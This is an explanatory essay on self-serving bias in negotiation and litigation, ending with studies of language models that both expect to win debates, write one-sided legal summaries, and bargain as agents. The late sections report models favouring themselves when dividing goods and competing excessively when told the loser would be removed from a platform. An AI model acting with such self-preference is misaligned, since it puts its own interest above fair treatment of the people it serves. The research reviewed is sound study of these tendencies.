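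The size of the benefit therefore remains uncertain. Scientific American's *A Fun DIY Science Goodie*, which quotes Loewenstein on the research, describes the exercise as having "helped a bit". That suggests a much smaller effect than a drop in the failure rate from 35 to 4 per cent, but it is closer to the overall results.

### When only one side doubts itself

In the MBA experiment, either both members of a pair listed their weaknesses or neither did, so it cannot show what happens to someone who lists them when the other member does not.

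In the earlier lawsuit over 100,000, a trial would cost each side 10,000, and the plaintiff put her chance of winning at 0.7 while the defendant put it at 0.4. Suppose her true chance is 0.55. The trial they are heading for would then bring her 45,000 on average and cost the defendant 65,000. If both correct their estimates, they would both prefer any settlement between those amounts to a trial, and the midpoint gives her 55,000. If only she corrects hers, the defendant still won't pay more than 50,000, and the midpoint falls to 47,500. She then gets 2,500 more than she would on average at trial, while the defendant saves 17,500.

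In other cases, the plaintiff would get less by correcting her estimate. If the defendant had the right estimate from the start, he would pay up to 65,000. With her estimate at 0.7, she would hold out for at least 60,000, and the midpoint between their limits would be 62,500. If she corrected her estimate to 0.55, the midpoint would fall to 55,000. She could also overcorrect. If the defendant mistakenly estimated 0.4 and she came to agree with him, the midpoint would be 40,000, less than the trial was worth to her.

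How much self-doubt hurts a negotiator may also depend on who makes the offers. Landeo describes two models that combine bias with private information, and in both the plaintiff makes a single demand that the defendant can accept or refuse. In the first, by Amy Farmer and Paul Pecorino, the plaintiff's bias reduces her own payoff because it leads to more trials. In the second, by Landeo and colleagues, bias commits both sides to tougher positions, but only the defendant benefits. In these models, correcting their own bias would help plaintiffs but might hurt defendants.

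Trial results can make doubting one's own case look more profitable than it is. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study by Randall Kiser and colleagues of some 2,000 civil trials in California. Sixty-one per cent of the plaintiffs got less at trial than an offer they had refused, by $43,100 on average. Only 24 per cent of the defendants paid more at trial than the plaintiff had offered to accept, but they paid an average of $1.14 million more. Averaged over all the trials, these losses came to about $26,000 per case for plaintiffs and about $274,000 for defendants. Before legal costs, plaintiffs as a group therefore gained by refusing to settle, although most of them lost.

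A court could avoid one-sided self-doubt by requiring both parties to list the weaknesses in their own cases. Babcock and colleagues suggest doing this in mediation or at the pretrial conferences that American federal judges can already order. Each side would keep its list private, so neither could use the other's admissions against it. But the court would then find it hard to tell whether a party had done the exercise honestly, and a party that expected the other to take it seriously could gain by making less effort itself.

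## Teacher pay and wage arbitration: experienced negotiators with money at stake

The students in the accident experiments bargained once, for a few dollars or a grade. Union leaders and employers negotiate over many people's pay, and a strike can cost both sides far more than the amount in dispute. If self-serving bias matters outside the laboratory, it should show up in their disputes.

Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein (1996), in *Choosing the Wrong Pond*, looked for self-serving bias in Pennsylvania's public school negotiations. According to Scientific American, the researchers wrote to every school-board president and teachers' union head in the state to ask which other districts they considered comparable to their own. They then combined the answers with data on contract negotiations. As they had predicted, the districts that unions listed paid teachers more than the districts that boards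 listed. Strikes were also more common where the two lists differed more.

Suppose a district's six neighbours pay their teachers $40,000, $42,000, $44,000, $46,000, $48,000 and $50,000. If the union compares the district with the top four, the average is $47,000. If the board uses the bottom four, the average is $43,000. The averages differ by $4,000, even though both sides have every salary right and two of the neighbours are on both lists.

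### Choosing a comparison instead of predicting an outcome

The judge's award shows a motorcyclist whether her forecast was wrong, but a union that has picked the wrong neighbouring districts for comparison gets no such feedback. A strike reveals how long each side can hold out, but not which districts are similar. Exchanging information doesn't help much either, because both sides may already know what every district pays.

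The lists can block a deal even when the contract zone is wide, as Ana and Ben's ideas of a fair share did. They could also affect forecasts, because a union that thinks its own list is the obvious one may expect parents to support a strike and the board to give in quickly. The Pennsylvania results fit either explanation.

Babcock and Loewenstein say the study demonstrates that the bias affects strikes. Autor raises several doubts, including that the answers may have been strategic. A union president who plans to cite the best-paying districts in negotiations has little reason to give a researcher a different list. The lists would then reflect how hard each side meant to bargain, and hard bargaining could itself explain the strikes.

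Autor also asks whether the choices were self-serving. Teachers might compare districts by cost of living, and boards by what local taxpayers can afford. Each side's standard would be sensible and happen to favour it, although choosing a standard because it favours your side is a form of the bias.

The researchers also did not randomly assign the lists, so a third factor may explain both the lists and the strikes. For example, years of hostility could make the two sides disagree about everything, including neighbouring districts, and also make them more willing to strike. Varied pay among nearby districts would give both sides more room to choose which districts to list, and might also make a fair salary harder for even unbiased people to identify.

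### When past losers expect compensation

Unions and employers also have to decide whether earlier contracts should affect the new one. A union that accepted a pay freeze last time may think it is owed something, while the employer may consider the matter closed. Researchers can randomly assign negotiators a bargaining history only in a laboratory.

Dezső, Loewenstein and colleagues (2015), in *The pernicious role of asymmetric history in negotiations*, ran two experiments with 196 pairs in Budapest. Each pair earned money by answering trivia questions, and in most pairs the person with more correct answers took everything. Each participant then earned more money with a partner and negotiated how to divide it. When the winner and loser stayed together, 27.7 per cent of pairs failed to agree, compared with 8.6 per cent when losers faced someone else's winner and 7.7 per cent among pairs who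 had split the first sum equally. Losers therefore held out because they faced the person who had gained at their expense, not simply because they had lost.

These winners had answered more questions correctly, so they may have felt they deserved the money. Dezsö and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-Serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, removed this difference by using coin flips to decide who was paid. Both members of a pair did the same simple task, and each could earn 1,500 forints (about €5). In some pairs, one flip decided which member was paid. In others, each person had a separate flip, so one person's win did not come at the other's expense. The pairs then took a quiz, pooled their earnings and had three rounds to agree on how to divide them. Among pairs with one winner and one loser, 22 per cent failed to agree after a shared flip, compared with 7 per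 cent after separate flips.

Before bargaining, the participants said what they thought their fair share was. After a shared flip, losers on average thought they should get 35 per cent more than they had contributed to the pool, while winners thought they should get almost exactly what they had contributed. Students with no stake in the result would have given the losers 54 per cent more than their contribution. By this standard, the winners were biased in their own favour and the losers asked for too little. After separate flips, the neutral students would have given losers only 6 per cent more than their contribution, while the losers thought they deserved 14 per cent more.

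Optimism about the fallback is unlikely to have caused these failures. At an impasse, the two sides lost a fifth of the pooled money and a computer divided the rest at random, with every division equally likely. Each side could therefore expect 40 per cent, so an even split would have been better for both. The one thing participants had to forecast was the neutral students' average view of a fair share, because they earned a bonus if their own view was close to it. The winners still failed to predict that outsiders would favour compensation.

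### Two kinds of arbitration

Many American states do not let police officers and firefighters strike. If they and their employers cannot agree, an arbitrator sets their pay. In *conventional arbitration*, the arbitrator can choose any figure. In *final-offer arbitration*, each side submits an offer and the arbitrator must pick one of the two.

Final-offer arbitration was meant to solve a problem with conventional arbitration. If conventional arbitrators tend to split the difference, each side has a reason to take an extreme position and avoid concessions. An extreme position is risky under final-offer rules because the arbitrator may choose the other side's offer. By 1981, ten states used conventional arbitration for some or all of their public employees and ten used final-offer arbitration. Studies of both systems found that many more disputes settled under final-offer rules.

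Farber and Bazerman (1989), in *Divergent Expectations as a Cause of Disagreement in Bargaining*, used this difference to test whether optimism explains why negotiations fail. They accepted that negotiators are optimistic, but asked whether that optimism could explain the settlement rates. In an earlier experiment by Margaret Neale and Bazerman, negotiators on average put the chance that the arbitrator would choose their offer at 68 per cent, although only half of all offers can win.

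### Why optimism alone does not fit the settlement rates

As in a lawsuit, optimism shrinks the contract zone by the difference between the awards the two sides expect. Let Z be the size of the zone when both expect the same award. Z is then the largest difference in expected awards that still leaves room for a deal. If negotiators are equally optimistic under both systems, and optimism is the main reason they fail to agree, Z should be larger under the system with more settlements.

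The calculations in Bazerman and Farber (1987), an earlier version of the paper, point the other way. In their model, arbitration is costly because both sides dislike risk and neither knows what the arbitrator will decide. With conventional arbitration,

Z = (a + b)v/2,

where v is the variance of the award, and a and b measure how much the union and the employer dislike risk. Greater uncertainty gives both sides more reason to settle.

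To estimate this uncertainty, they used professional arbitrators' decisions in 25 hypothetical cases. The arbitrators relied mainly on their own view of the facts, and gave the offers even less weight when they were far apart. Suppose both sides expect the arbitrator to prefer a pay rise of about 10 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. In conventional arbitration, the best offers for moderately cautious negotiators are then 13.2 points apart. The arbitrator gives these offers only about 6 per cent of the weight, so almost all the uncertainty about the arbitrator's view remains, and Z is 1.8 points.

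Under final-offer rules, each side moderates its offer to improve its chance of winning. The best offers are only 2.5 points apart, so each side has less to fear from losing, and Z is 0.7 points. If the union expected an award 1 point higher than the employer did, they could still settle under conventional arbitration but not under final-offer rules. Optimism should therefore cause more disputes under final-offer rules, but the studies found fewer.

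The result did not depend on how much weight arbitrators gave to the offers. When Bazerman and Farber assumed that arbitrators came much closer to splitting the difference, the offers moved further apart but Z stayed the same. The exception was when both sides barely disliked risk, which made the two zones about the same size.

A simple model of private information has the same problem, because it also predicts fewer disputes when failure is more costly. Bazerman and Farber suggest two explanations that fit better. First, negotiators may worry that the arbitrator will hear about any concession they make. A union that plans to ask the arbitrator for 10 per cent will hesitate to propose settling for 8. This matters more in conventional arbitration, where the best offers are further from any likely settlement. Civil courts avoid the problem by not admitting settlement offers as evidence. Second,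 final-offer rules may make negotiators think about how their offer will look to someone else.

Farber and Bazerman's test assumes that negotiators are equally optimistic under both arbitration systems. But if the second explanation is right and final-offer rules make people consider an outsider's view, those rules may also make them less optimistic, as listing the weaknesses in their own case did for the students. Optimism could then differ between the two systems and still be the main cause of impasse.

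*The Chilling Effect Of Optimism* (Dickinson, 2003) shows that optimism also pushes final offers further apart than those of unbiased parties, especially if the optimistic parties are naive about the other side's beliefs. Contract zones calculated for parties with the same expectations may therefore be a poor guide to how optimists behave. But the wider gap between offers does not explain the higher settlement rate, since it weakens the main advantage of final-offer rules.

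The settlement rates are also less certain than they seemed in the 1980s. In some later laboratory comparisons, final-offer arbitration produced as many disputes as conventional arbitration, or more, depending on the procedure.

### Optimism compared with dislike of risk

Farber and Bazerman's argument also relies on dislike of risk to move the sides toward agreement. In a later experiment, Dickinson measured both risk attitudes and beliefs to see which affected bargaining more.

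An example shows why he needed both. Suppose a bargainer will get either $100 or $200 if talks fail, with equal chances. Someone who is unbiased and indifferent to risk will accept no less than $150. Someone who values money by its square root will accept about $146. But if that second person thinks the chance of getting $200 is 54 per cent, their minimum rises to about $150, so the minimum alone doesn't show that they are cautious.

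Dickinson's participants first chose between safer and riskier gambles, then bargained with the same anonymous partner for 15 rounds. On average they disliked risk but were optimistic about what they would get without a deal. The optimists were significantly more likely to end up in a dispute and took tougher final positions. Dislike of risk had no statistically significant effect on the number of disputes, though there was some evidence that it led people to accept less.

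If the same is true of unions and employers, the size of Z is a poor predictor of how often they will settle, because Z comes entirely from their dislike of risk. Uncertainty about the award could even make agreement harder by giving each side more room for optimism. Dickinson therefore recommends making the result of an impasse more predictable. Earlier writers had recommended making it less predictable, hoping that uncertainty would frighten negotiators into settling. However, the stakes in his experiment were small, and people may be more cautious when a year's pay is at risk.

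### Baseball salaries

Major League Baseball also uses final-offer arbitration to settle salary disputes between players and their clubs. According to *File and Trial*, an analysis from the Society for American Baseball Research, some players with between two and three years of service can use the system a year early. The extra year of arbitration can also raise their pay in later years, so they have more at stake than one season's salary.

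In *The Causes of Bargaining Failure*, Farmer, Pecorino and Stango (2004) used baseball to study why negotiations break down. Dickinson cites their work as evidence that optimistic bargainers have more disputes.

Final offers can help separate optimism from private information. A player who asks for an unusually high salary may have a stronger case than his club realises, or he may overrate himself. His offer should win about as often as other players' offers if his case is strong, but less often if he overrates himself, in which case he would on average have earned more by asking for less. But this comparison covers only players who went to a hearing, and they may be more optimistic than those who settled.

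### Hired experts in New Jersey

In *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents*, Ashenfelter and Dahl (2005) applied similar reasoning to 896 final-offer cases in New Jersey between 1978 and 1995. Nearly all concerned police officers or firefighters. Either side could hire an expert, usually a lawyer, to help prepare its offer and present its case.

In their model, the arbitrator chooses the offer closer to the pay rise that he or she would have preferred. Unbiased parties should each win about half the time, because a side with a weaker case makes a more modest offer. A biased side makes an offer too far from what arbitrators want and loses more often. For parties who do not mind risk, the expected gap between the offers is

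dₑ + dᵤ + 2.5σ,

where dₑ and dᵤ are the employer's and the union's biases, and σ is the standard deviation of arbitrators' preferred awards. An expert who corrects a client's bias should therefore narrow the gap.

| Who hired an expert | Share of cases the employer won |
|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% |
| Union only | 19% |
| Employer only | 71% |
| Both sides | 45% |

Hiring an expert raised a side's chance of winning by about 25 percentage points, but the advantage disappeared if the other side hired one too. For each side separately, an expert was well worth the fee. In the mid-1980s, a union's legal costs were about $5,000 and an employer's were up to $15,000. A permanent 1 per cent pay rise was worth $2,000 to $3,000 per officer, so an expert could pay off in a dispute covering as few as five to ten officers. But both sides would have saved money if neither had hired one.

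Experts may have been more useful at first because they helped bring the two sides' offers closer together. When employers hired an expert, the gap between the offers was 0.44 percentage points smaller on average. Almost all of this reduction came in the first six years, when employers with experts offered substantially more. Union experts had no such effect in any period. Ashenfelter and Dahl infer that employers began with unrealistic hopes, that experts corrected them, and that employers later had realistic expectations with or without an expert. The experts' effect on arbitrators stayed about the same throughout, so after the early years employers' experts seem to have served mainly to win cases.

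Experts might also moderate their clients' offers to raise their own win rates. A high win rate helps attract clients, so a lawyer may prefer a modest offer that is likely to win to a bolder one that would bring the client more on average. This motive would not easily explain why the effect faded or why it appeared only among employers.

Ashenfelter and Dahl later put less emphasis on bias. The published version of their paper, *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents* (2012), attributes the early pattern to employers gradually learning how much experts help, or to experts giving their clients information. An employer who did not realise how much the union's lawyer would sway the arbitrator would offer too little and lose, even without wishful thinking about its own case.

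The New Jersey records suggest that the errors students make in a half-hour experiment may shrink over several years of real disputes. In cases without experts, the gap between the two sides' offers fell from about 2.5 percentage points in the early years to 1.0 in the last years. Much of this learning must have spread between towns, since 41 per cent of the municipalities went to arbitration only once. But negotiations had already failed in all these cases, so we cannot tell from the records whether more realistic offers led to more settlements. Ashenfelter and Dahl also had to infer each side's expectations from its offers.

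The Pennsylvania researchers asked negotiators directly for their views, but could not control which districts the negotiators used for comparison. A state mediator could come closer to an experiment by randomly choosing some pairs of negotiators and giving them an agreed list of comparable districts before talks begin. If those pairs had fewer strikes than the others, hostility between the two sides could not explain the difference.

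## Language models that both expect to win a debate

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can be copied exactly, so a researcher can put the same model on both sides of a debate, which is impossible with a person in a wage dispute. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) ran debates between different models and between copies of the same model, and asked each debater how likely it was to win. Only one side can win a debate, so accurate estimates would average 50 per cent.

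The study used ten models from early 2025, including OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models debated six policy motions in pairs, such as whether the G20 countries should share one carbon market instead of each setting its own carbon tax. Both models first wrote an opening speech without seeing the other's. Each then wrote a rebuttal, which had to quote and answer the opponent's claims, and a final speech comparing the two cases. After each speech, the model that wrote it estimated its chance of winning from 0 to 100.

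There were 60 debates in each of four conditions. The level of optimism in the table is twice the average estimate, minus one.

| Debaters | Estimate after opening speech | After rebuttal | After final speech | Level of optimism, first to last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 0.46 to 0.67 |
| Copies of one model | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 0.28 to 0.50 |
| Copies told that their odds were 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0 to 0.14 |
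| Copies that saw each other's estimates | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 0.27 to 0.48 |

Average confidence rose in every condition. A debater can reasonably gain confidence when its opponent argues badly, but the opponent should then lose confidence, so the two changes should cancel out on average. Prasad and Nguyen cite a study in which American college debaters put their own chances of winning at 65 per cent on average. The copies gave about the same figure after their opening speeches, though the students' estimates varied much more.

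### Checking the 61.7 per cent figure

Both sides claimed a better than 75 per cent chance of winning in 37 of the 60 debates between different models (61.7 per cent), and in 32.5 per cent of all 240 debates. The paper's abstract gives the 61.7 per cent figure for debates in general.

The paper also says that both sides finished above 50 per cent in 61.7 per cent of all 240 debates, but its own breakdown of the final estimates puts that share at 87.5 per cent. The lower figure is correct for debates between copies that knew their odds were 50 per cent, which may explain the mistake. When different models debated, both sides finished above 50 per cent every time.

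Each model estimated its chance of winning before seeing the opponent's latest speech. The two debaters therefore had slightly different information, and both could have had good reason to be confident in a particular debate. Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling it logically impossible for both sides to be more than 75 per cent sure of winning. But differences in information cannot raise the average of accurate estimates above 50 per cent, so the averages are better evidence of bias than any single debate.

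This argument holds regardless of who won, which matters because the verdicts were unreliable. A panel of six AI judges was unanimous on only 23 of the 60 debates between different models, and the side opposing the motion won 72 per cent of them. Even if opposing a motion was easier, the models supporting it should have given themselves a correspondingly low chance of winning.

### What the estimates would mean for a settlement

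Suppose the debate were a trial between two of these debaters, with 100 units going to the winner. They could settle only if the trial's joint cost, as a share of the stake, was at least as large as their level of optimism. For an average pair of different models, the trial would have to cost at least 46 units after the opening speeches and 67 after the final ones. For copies, it would have to cost at least 28 and 50. Copies that knew their odds were even could settle after the opening speeches whatever the trial cost, but after the final ones it would have to cost at least 14. At Ana and Ben's cost of 20 units, only this last pair would still have a contract zone after the debate.

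In 56 of the 60 debates between different models, both sides finished more than 50 per cent confident of winning and at least one finished more than 75 per cent confident, so their level of optimism was more than 0.25. None of those pairs could have settled if a trial cost 20 units. The same is true of 41 of the 60 debates between copies of the same model that were not told their odds.

Exchanging arguments drove the models' estimates of their chances of winning further apart, so the best time to settle would have been before the debate. Ambiguous information had the same effect in Loewenstein and Moore's experiment. In Smith and Stam's model of war, by contrast, fighting can bring estimates together.

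However, nobody offered the models a settlement, and settling would not have saved them anything. It is also unclear how far the estimates reflect the models' beliefs, because Prasad and Nguyen presented them as bets under rules that did not reward honesty. The winner collected both sides' bets, so a debater's own bet affected only how much it could lose. To maximise its tokens, a debater should have bet nothing, however confident it was. The models mostly seem to have treated the bet as a probability anyway. Where their private notes contained a percentage, another model judged that the bet matched it about 90 per cent of the time in debates between different models, and about 80 to 84 per cent of the time in debates between copies of the same model.

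A model's stated confidence may also have little effect on what it does. In *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026), models answering exam questions reported an average confidence of 99.5 per cent when right and 97.2 per cent when wrong. Those that later switched to other models' answers had started out almost as confident as those that did not. In *CRAwDAD* (2025), two models discussed questions about cause and effect, and the discussion corrected 577 wrong answers that the first speaker had been more than 90 per cent sure of. A model that gives itself an 83 per cent chance of winning at trial might therefore accept a modest offer, although the models in these two studies had no assigned side to defend.

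### Different training or the assigned side

After the opening speeches, two copies of the same model were about three-fifths as optimistic as two different models, and by the end they were three-quarters as optimistic. Two debaters with the same training and the same facts can therefore be optimistic enough to rule out most settlements.

The comparison does not show how much different training adds. Prasad and Nguyen told the copies that their opponent was equally competent but did not tell the different models this, so each of those could have based its estimate on being the better debater. It would be fairer to tell different models that they were evenly matched, or not to tell copies who they were facing. In one extra test, Prasad and Nguyen told copies that their opponent was highly skilled. The copies' average estimate started at 63.9 per cent, almost the same as for copies facing an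 equal, and rose to 70.6 per cent. How the opponent's skill was described therefore had little effect on the opening estimates, but no group of copies debated without any description of the opponent.

The assigned side may not be the cause either, because a model might give a high number whenever someone asks about its chance of success. Prasad and Nguyen note that people tend to mean about 70 per cent by words such as "likely", and that training on human preferences makes models more likely to give ratings of 7 out of 10. To test this, researchers could show the debate to two neutral copies of the model and ask one for the supporter's chance of winning and the other for the opponent's. If those answers also added up to far more than 100 per cent, taking a side could not be the explanation. Researchers could also have a model read a finished debate before learning which side it represents,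 as in the motorcycle accident experiments.

A model's own opinion of the motion could also affect its confidence. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) recorded each model's view before the debate, which lets readers separate that view from the side the model was assigned. But copies of one model should start with the same view, so if that view made the supporter more confident, it should have made the opponent less confident.

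Training affects how optimistic a model is about its chances. By the end of their debates, copies of Alibaba's QwQ-32B put their chances of winning at 88 per cent on average, a level of optimism of 0.77. Copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash put theirs at 49 per cent, so an average pair could settle even if a trial cost nothing.

### Attempts to lower the estimates

By Aumann's reasoning, a debater should become less confident when it learns that an equally able opponent also expects to win. Showing the copies each other's estimates made almost no difference, possibly because the models treated public estimates as bluffs. Their final average was 74.2 per cent when they could see each other's estimates and 75.2 per cent when they could not. Estimates also differed from the percentages in the models' private notes slightly more often when the opponent could see the estimates. There is some doubt about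 whether these copies knew their odds, because the prompt in the paper's appendix says the odds were exactly 50 per cent, while the main text treats the copies as not having been told.

Prasad and Nguyen also asked copies to consider why their opponent might win, much as Babcock and colleagues had asked students to list the weaknesses in their own case. The average estimate then rose by only 3 points during the debate instead of 11. But it started higher, at 67.0 per cent, and ended at 70.1, so the level of optimism was still 0.40. With another prompt, which encouraged the models to reason from different perspectives, the average estimate ended at 76.7 per cent, slightly higher than with no help.

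Telling the copies that their odds were 50 per cent worked much better, but some of them may just have repeated the number. When told this, o3-mini gave estimates of exactly 50 every time, after both the opening and final speeches. An estimate of 50 does not show that the model would have accepted an even split. Real litigants also rarely have anyone to tell them the true odds.

Telling a model to be neutral may not remove its preference for itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) tested whether this preference was just role-playing. If it were, assigning models the role of an unbiased model should have removed most of it, but the paper describes the preference as resistant to such instructions. Spamann's reminder to law students had a similarly weak effect.

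### Legal summaries written for one side

Two lawyers who ask the same model about the same case may get different accounts of it. In *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law*, Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer (2025) had OpenAI's o1 and Meta's Llama 3.3 summarise 200 rulings of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court. The models wrote one summary of each ruling with no assigned role, one as a judge, and one for each side. Other models then listed the facts in each ruling, labelled them as good or bad for one of the parties, and checked which facts each summary included.

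The measured tilt was small. For criminal cases, the measure was the share of facts helpful to the defence that a summary included, minus the share of harmful facts it included. This was only 1 to 2 percentage points higher in defence lawyers' summaries than in prosecutors'. For the court's legal reasoning, the difference was about 7 points. The selection of facts favoured the defence even more in summaries with no assigned role than in the defence lawyers' summaries.

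People with Swiss legal training saw a much clearer difference when they read the summaries of ten of the cases. In the five criminal cases, they judged that all of o1's summaries for the defence favoured the defence, compared with fewer than a fifth of its summaries for the prosecution. Two summaries can include nearly the same facts and still present them differently.

These results do not show that a model's own forecast changes with its role. For most lawyers' summaries, Cho and colleagues asked for arguments supporting the client and answers to likely objections, so the summaries were one-sided partly by request. They could still make human litigants more optimistic. If each side's lawyer reads only the version written for that side, both may enter negotiations with an unrealistic idea of how a judge will see the case. Cho and colleagues warn that a model could also infer a user's role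 from earlier conversations and tilt its summaries without being asked.

### When a model divides goods that it will share

Models can also have a stake in what counts as fair. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to find the fairest way to divide goods among people who valued them differently. In some versions, the model was one of the recipients rather than a bystander.

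The results were mixed. In one problem with three recipients, Gemini 1.5 Pro, as a bystander, most often gave the third person goods worth 52 points to that person. When the model was the third person, it most often gave itself 97 points and cut the second person's share from 40 to 20. GPT-4o, as a bystander, most often gave the second person 60 points, but when it was the second person, it most often took 20.

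Some of these changes may be noise, because listing the goods or people in a different order could also change a model's usual answer. Human participants in the original version of this task showed no clear bias. The task had no opponent who could refuse the proposed division, so even a strong bias would not have caused an impasse.

Competition may change how models behave. *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) put models in debates where the loser would be "removed from the platform" and found them excessively competitive. The researchers later interviewed each model twice, once after telling it that it had won and once after telling it that it had lost, regardless of the real result. The models often admitted that they had competed too hard, but their explanations differed depending on which result they had been told.

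### Negotiations between model agents

Newer models seem to reach agreement easily when a deal is available. In *TERMS-Bench* (2026), five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached a deal in 97.5 to 99.7 per cent of negotiations, apparently counting only those where one was possible. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) studied supply-chain negotiations with private information, where ideally rational agents would settle within two rounds whenever both could gain. More capable models obtained more of the available gains and were better at avoiding contracts that were worse for them than no deal.

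Neither result shows what happens when the two sides expect different things from a fight. Even a model that correctly predicts what will happen without a deal may not use the prediction well. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) found in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* that agents could accurately describe what the other side wanted but did not reliably use this knowledge to get better terms. The agents' final agreements depended heavily on the opening offers.

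Instructions can also block a deal even when neither side is optimistic about the fallback. In one example from *Sharing the Road* (2026), two agents told to be aggressive were still deadlocked after five rounds of bargaining over how autonomous and human-driven vehicles should share a road. In another, two agents told to be fair gradually reduced their claims and moved towards agreement.

No published experiment seems to have model agents bargain with a trial or arbitration as the fallback, or to repeat the debate study with models from 2026. But researchers have built most of what these experiments would need. The survey *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) covers systems that predict judgments and simulate courts. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) has model disputants bargain for up to five rounds with a mediator, and *Civil Court Simulation with Large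 Language Models* (2026) has a plaintiff, a defendant and a judge go through a five-stage trial.

Researchers could combine these systems by having two agents read the same file, privately predict the judge's award and try to settle. The simulated court would decide the cases that didn't settle. Comparing pairs of copies of one model with pairs of different models, all given the same information about their opponents, would show how much training matters. Telling some agents their side only after they make a prediction would show how much knowing the side matters. With thousands of cases, researchers could check whether the pairs whose predictions differed most were the ones that failed to settle.

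### Agents with different priors or ideas of fairness

Researchers were already concerned about bargaining failure between AI systems before these experiments. *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* (Clifton, 2020) sets out a research agenda on preventing conflict between AI systems powerful enough to transform society. It draws on game theory, international relations and other fields.

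In *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* (2020), Clifton considers people or organisations that each build an agent to act for them. They want a result that all of them consider fair and that each agent has reason to stick to. Even if they agree on what makes a good result, there may be several ways to achieve it, and two agents that follow different ones can do very badly. The agents may also have different priors. Suppose Ana and Ben tell their agents to divide the 100 units in proportion to each side's chance of winning in court. If each agent puts its own side's chance at 70 per cent, both will demand 70 units, even though they follow the same rule.

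One way to avoid this is to build a single agent that acts for both sides. If Ana and Ben have different priors, the plan that looks best to both will usually include a bet between them. Suppose the agent starts by giving their interests equal weight, and then a document turns up that Ana had given a 60 per cent chance of appearing and Ben 20 per cent. The agent would now give Ana's interests three times as much weight as Ben's. Both could accept this in advance, because each expects the evidence to favour his or her own prior. But the loser would later want to withdraw, so the agreement would have to be binding.

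More data may not remove the disagreement. Clifton points out in *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* that several models of another agent can fit the same observations. For example, a state that threatens to use nuclear weapons might be bluffing or serious. If its past behaviour fits both explanations equally well, two observers who have studied all of it can still reach different conclusions.

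Stastny and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examine agents that disagree about fairness. They argue that many tests of cooperation have one obviously cooperative outcome, whereas real bargaining problems often have several, each better for a different side. One agent might learn to maximise the total gain and another to divide it equally. Each might then treat the other's proposal as a refusal to cooperate, even though both are willing. In their experiments, agents that could accept more than one standard of fairness cooperated more often. However, an agent that will accept many standards is easier to exploit.

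### Why artificial agents might disagree less than people, or more

Developers often train different models on overlapping data, so two models may have more similar priors than two human litigants do. Their forecasts are also easier to check. Before using an agent, Ana could run it on thousands of past cases and see whether the sides it gave a 70 per cent chance of winning won about 70 per cent of the time. She would still not know how well it could judge an unusual case, but few people have a comparable record of forecasts.

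Unlike a real litigant, an agent can also forecast the outcome before anyone tells it which side it represents. Ana and Ben could give the same case file to one model, record its estimate of Ana's chances, and then have separate copies of the model negotiate for them. The estimate might be wrong, but if both sides relied on it, their expectations would not add up to more than 100 units.

Shared training alone offers less protection, because two copies of the same model both expected to win their debates. Agents from different companies may be further apart, since confidence can vary between models, as it did between QwQ-32B and Gemini 2.0 Flash. An agent's loyalty to its user could widen the gap. The user may give it only one side's documents or ask it to argue as forcefully as possible, and may prefer an agent that predicts victory to one that advises caution.

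Revealing a forecast can also put a party at a disadvantage. If Ana reveals that her agent gives her a 50 per cent chance of winning, Ben learns that she should accept 40 units. If he keeps his own forecast secret, he can offer her little more than that. A mediator could collect both forecasts privately and reveal only whether they left room for a deal. But each side would have a reason to exaggerate its forecast, unless the mediator could run the agents itself.
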